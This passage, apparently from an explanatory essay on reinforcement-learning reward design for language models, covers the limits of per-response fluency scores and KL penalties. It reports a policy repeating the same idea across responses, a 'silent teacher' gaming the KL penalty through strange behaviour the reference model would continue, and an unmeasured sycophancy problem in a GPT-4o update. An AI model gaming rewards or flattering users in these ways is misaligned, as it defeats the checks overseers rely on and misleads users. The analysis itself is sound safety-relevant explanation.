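A score for one response also can't detect defects that show up only across many. Each of Ziegler and colleagues' continuations in which someone smiles would pass a fluency test. To discourage the policy from writing about smiling every time, the reward would have to compare several responses, and the policy might then vary its wording while repeating the same idea.

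The KL penalty has these problems too. The silent teacher gamed this measure of closeness by finding strange behaviour that the reference model would readily continue, which kept it within its KL budget.

Developers can also leave a fluency measure out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop training. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints optimizes the measure far less than thousands of updates aimed at raising it. But this catches only defects that someone has thought to measure, and OpenAI did not measure sycophancy when it tested its GPT-4o update.
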